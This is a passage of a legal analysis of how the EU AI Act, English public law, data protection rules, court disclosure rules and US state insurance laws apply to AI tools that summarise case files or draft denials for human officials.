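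A tool that drafts Pell's denial is plainly high-risk, because it evaluates whether he is eligible. The tool that summarises Boyle's file may not be, because Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". One of the four qualifying conditions is that the system performs only a preparatory task.

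An agency would have several good arguments that a summary is preparatory. It comes before the assessment and contains no recommendation. The Act's preamble lists indexing, searching, translation and text processing as examples of preparation, and a summary is a form of text processing. Clerks have always prepared files for officials without being considered the decision makers. A broad reading of "high-risk" would also impose the same paperwork on a tool that lists documents by date as on one that drafts refusals, which might lead agencies to choose the more powerful tool.

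Boyle's lawyer would first argue from the purpose of the exemption. According to the preamble, preparatory tasks are exempt because they have very little effect on the later assessment. But the summary can have a large effect, since Boyle loses her claim if it omits the colleague's text. Unlike an index, a summary replaces the evidence for any official who doesn't go back to the file. The entry for courts is also a problem for the agency, because it covers systems that help a judge research and interpret facts, and choosing which facts matter is a large part of interpreting them.

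She could also argue that the system profiles people. A system on the list that does so is always high-risk, whatever its task. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's reliability or behaviour. An instruction to "list inconsistencies in the claimant's account" seems to require such an evaluation, while one to "list the documents in date order" does not.

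The lawyer's reading is more convincing for any summary that selects facts, and the agency's is right for lists and indexes. A supplier could reasonably claim the exemption for a tool that produces a chronology with a page reference for every document, but should not claim it for one that produces a 200-word account of the case or a list of the issues in dispute. The supplier makes the first assessment and must document its reasons, but it has an obvious interest in finding its tool exempt. No court has yet had to decide whether a case summary is preparatory, since the duties don't apply until the end of 2027.

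If the tool is high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires it to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Its supplier must enable the overseer to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias, which few other laws mention by name.

Awareness is a weak requirement, though, since training didn't fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from faulty advice. Article 14 requires the system to let Pell's referee check the draft, but doesn't require her to do so. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The legislators chose not to require anything as specific for a benefit denial.

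### The legal opinion on the Home Office tools

Few of these arguments will reach a court if claimants don't know that a model was involved. This point is central to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), in which three barristers give a legal opinion on the two asylum tools. Open Rights Group, a campaign group, commissioned the opinion and published it in March. It is the fullest legal analysis of AI summaries in government so far, but it is advice to a critic of the tools rather than a ruling, and the barristers wrote it from public information before the summarisation tool went live.

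They do not claim that the model decides asylum cases. They wrote that, from what was known, caseworkers did not appear to be delegating their decisions or giving up their independent judgement. They also accept that a caseworker's reasoning raises no legal problem if she uses the summary but properly considers all the source material. Their criticism has four main parts.

The first concerns what the Home Office found out before using the tools. In English law, the *Tameside* duty, named after a 1976 case, requires a public body to take reasonable steps to inform itself before it acts. The barristers think this required the Home Office to measure both tools' errors, their effect on the quality of decisions and the risk of discrimination, and to consider alternatives that might save as much time. The pilots could not have detected quite large effects on who was granted asylum, which supports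 the barristers' case. However, courts usually let the public body decide how much inquiry is enough, and intervene only if its choice was unreasonable.

The second argument is that an individual decision is unlawful if a summary caused the caseworker to overlook relevant evidence or rely on a material mistake of fact. The barristers cited the pilot's figure for inaccurate summaries, but those summaries never reached caseworkers. The later checks on live summaries are better evidence for this argument.

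The barristers also wrote that they could see no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material. But the Home Office had already said, in a freedom of information reply that the opinion quotes, that caseworkers must review the full transcript, and ministers repeated this to Parliament in April. This part of the opinion is now weaker. The remaining question is whether caseworkers follow the instruction, and a court would need evidence on that.

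### The right to see the summary

In the third and boldest part, on fairness, the barristers argue that asylum seekers have a common law right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and how, and to see the summary. They compare this with earlier cases in which public bodies unfairly withheld material. In one, from 2008, the Court of Appeal ruled that the body that assesses drugs for the National Health Service should have given a manufacturer a working copy of the economic model behind its advice, so the company could test it.

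The government says the tool is only "an additional aide" and does not replace the caseworker's duty to review the transcript, and it gave this as its reason for not telling claimants. It could add that a caseworker's own notes may also contain mistakes, and that nobody thinks fairness requires her to send them to the claimant before she decides. A claimant who has his interview transcript can already correct the evidence itself.

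The strength of that answer depends on whether the caseworker reads everything. The invented man whom the police mistook for a party member could read his transcript, find it accurate and never learn that the summary had left out the point about the police. If he saw the summary, he could correct it in a few minutes. A court might hesitate to make every internal note disclosable, but it could distinguish notes a caseworker makes while reading the evidence from a text she is given before she reads it. According to the opinion, failing to tell claimants is "likely to be unlawful". The argument is good, but that conclusion seems too confident because no court has recognised such a right in this setting.

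Data protection law is a more ordinary way to get the same document. A summary of an interview is personal data, so in principle the man can ask for a copy, have mistakes corrected and have missing information added. An exemption for immigration control applies only where using these rights would be likely to harm that control, and the barristers can't see how it would. But he won't know to ask unless somebody tells him the summary exists.

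The barristers go further and say that any inaccurate summary breaches the law, which looks overstated. The GDPR requires data to be accurate, but it also requires every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, so one bad summary in a well-checked system may be lawful. The failure rate of the live summaries, with so few checks, is much harder to excuse.

The last part concerns the equality duty, which requires public bodies in Britain to give proper thought to how a policy affects groups such as women or ethnic minorities. The barristers could not be satisfied that the Home Office had done so, because it had not published its assessment. But the duty is to think about the effects, and the unpublished assessment may show that the Home Office did. Rickman found that one model described women's illnesses more vaguely than men's, which is the kind of effect officials should look for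 in such an assessment.

EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reported the group's view that the opinion "opens the way to legal challenges". The first person to bring a challenge may struggle to show that AI affected their claim, for the same reasons that omissions are hard to find.

Britain also has a public register for this purpose, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which central departments must use for tools in its scope. In February the barristers found one Home Office entry, for software that sorts visitor visa applications by likely complexity. Neither asylum tool was listed, and Alsherif and Deen reported in June that both were still missing. The register covers tools rather than individual cases, so a claimant could learn from an entry that the Home Office summarises interviews with AI, but not what his own summary contains.

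### What courts have to disclose

Rules about AI in court mostly bind lawyers, not judges, so McNall's disclosure of his use of Copilot was voluntary.

California's rules on disclosing AI use differ for judges who are deciding cases. Since 2025, Rule 10.430 of the state's court rules has required courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy on it. The policy must require disclosure when a work provided to the public consists "entirely" of AI output, so adding a single human-written sentence may be enough to avoid the duty. The rule covers court staff, but it covers judges only when they are not deciding cases. A separate standard says that judges deciding cases should consider disclosure. The judges testing AI in Los Angeles can therefore sign a ruling first drafted by AI without telling the parties.

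Brazil's National Council of Justice took a more useful approach in Resolution 615 of 2025. A judge who drafts with generative AI may choose whether to mention it in the ruling, but the court's internal system must record it automatically. Even if the parties don't find out, an auditor can still count the drafts and examine a sample. California's SB 524 protects police reports more than either approach protects judgments, since officers must disclose that they used AI and keep the first draft.

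From December 2027, the AI Act will give claimants in the EU more than any of these. Agencies that use a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about people will have to tell those people. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision will be able to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role. Both rights apply only if the system is high-risk, so if a supplier successfully classifies its summary tool as preparatory, Boyle has no right under the Act to learn that the official read a summary.

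### Insurance denials

American states have written some of the most direct rules on human review for health insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars an AI tool from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may make that decision, and must do so by "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

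This test differs from the others because it lists what the approver has to look at. A doctor who signs a model's draft denial after five minutes complies with the law if she spent that time on the patient's history, but not if she spent it on the draft. The batch denials that ProPublica reported at Cigna could not meet this standard.

Texas's SB 815, passed in 2025, prohibits an automated system from making a decision against a patient "wholly or partly". A draft denial that a doctor quickly signs looks like a decision that the system partly made, so the Texas law could cover a case that falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An insurer would reply that the system only proposed the denial and the doctor decided, so the dispute would again depend on what she did before signing. Arizona addresses that step in a law that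 took effect in the summer of 2026. The reviewing doctor must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, whether a colleague or a machine.

These laws cover medical necessity, so they would not help Pell, or a driver whose insurer pays only part of a repair bill. They are also less clear about summaries than about draft denials. If a doctor reads a model's one-page summary of a 200-page medical record, the insurer could say that the doctor has reviewed the patient's history, and the patient could object that the doctor has reviewed only the model's version of it. SB 1120 does not settle this question, and no court appears to have ruled on it.
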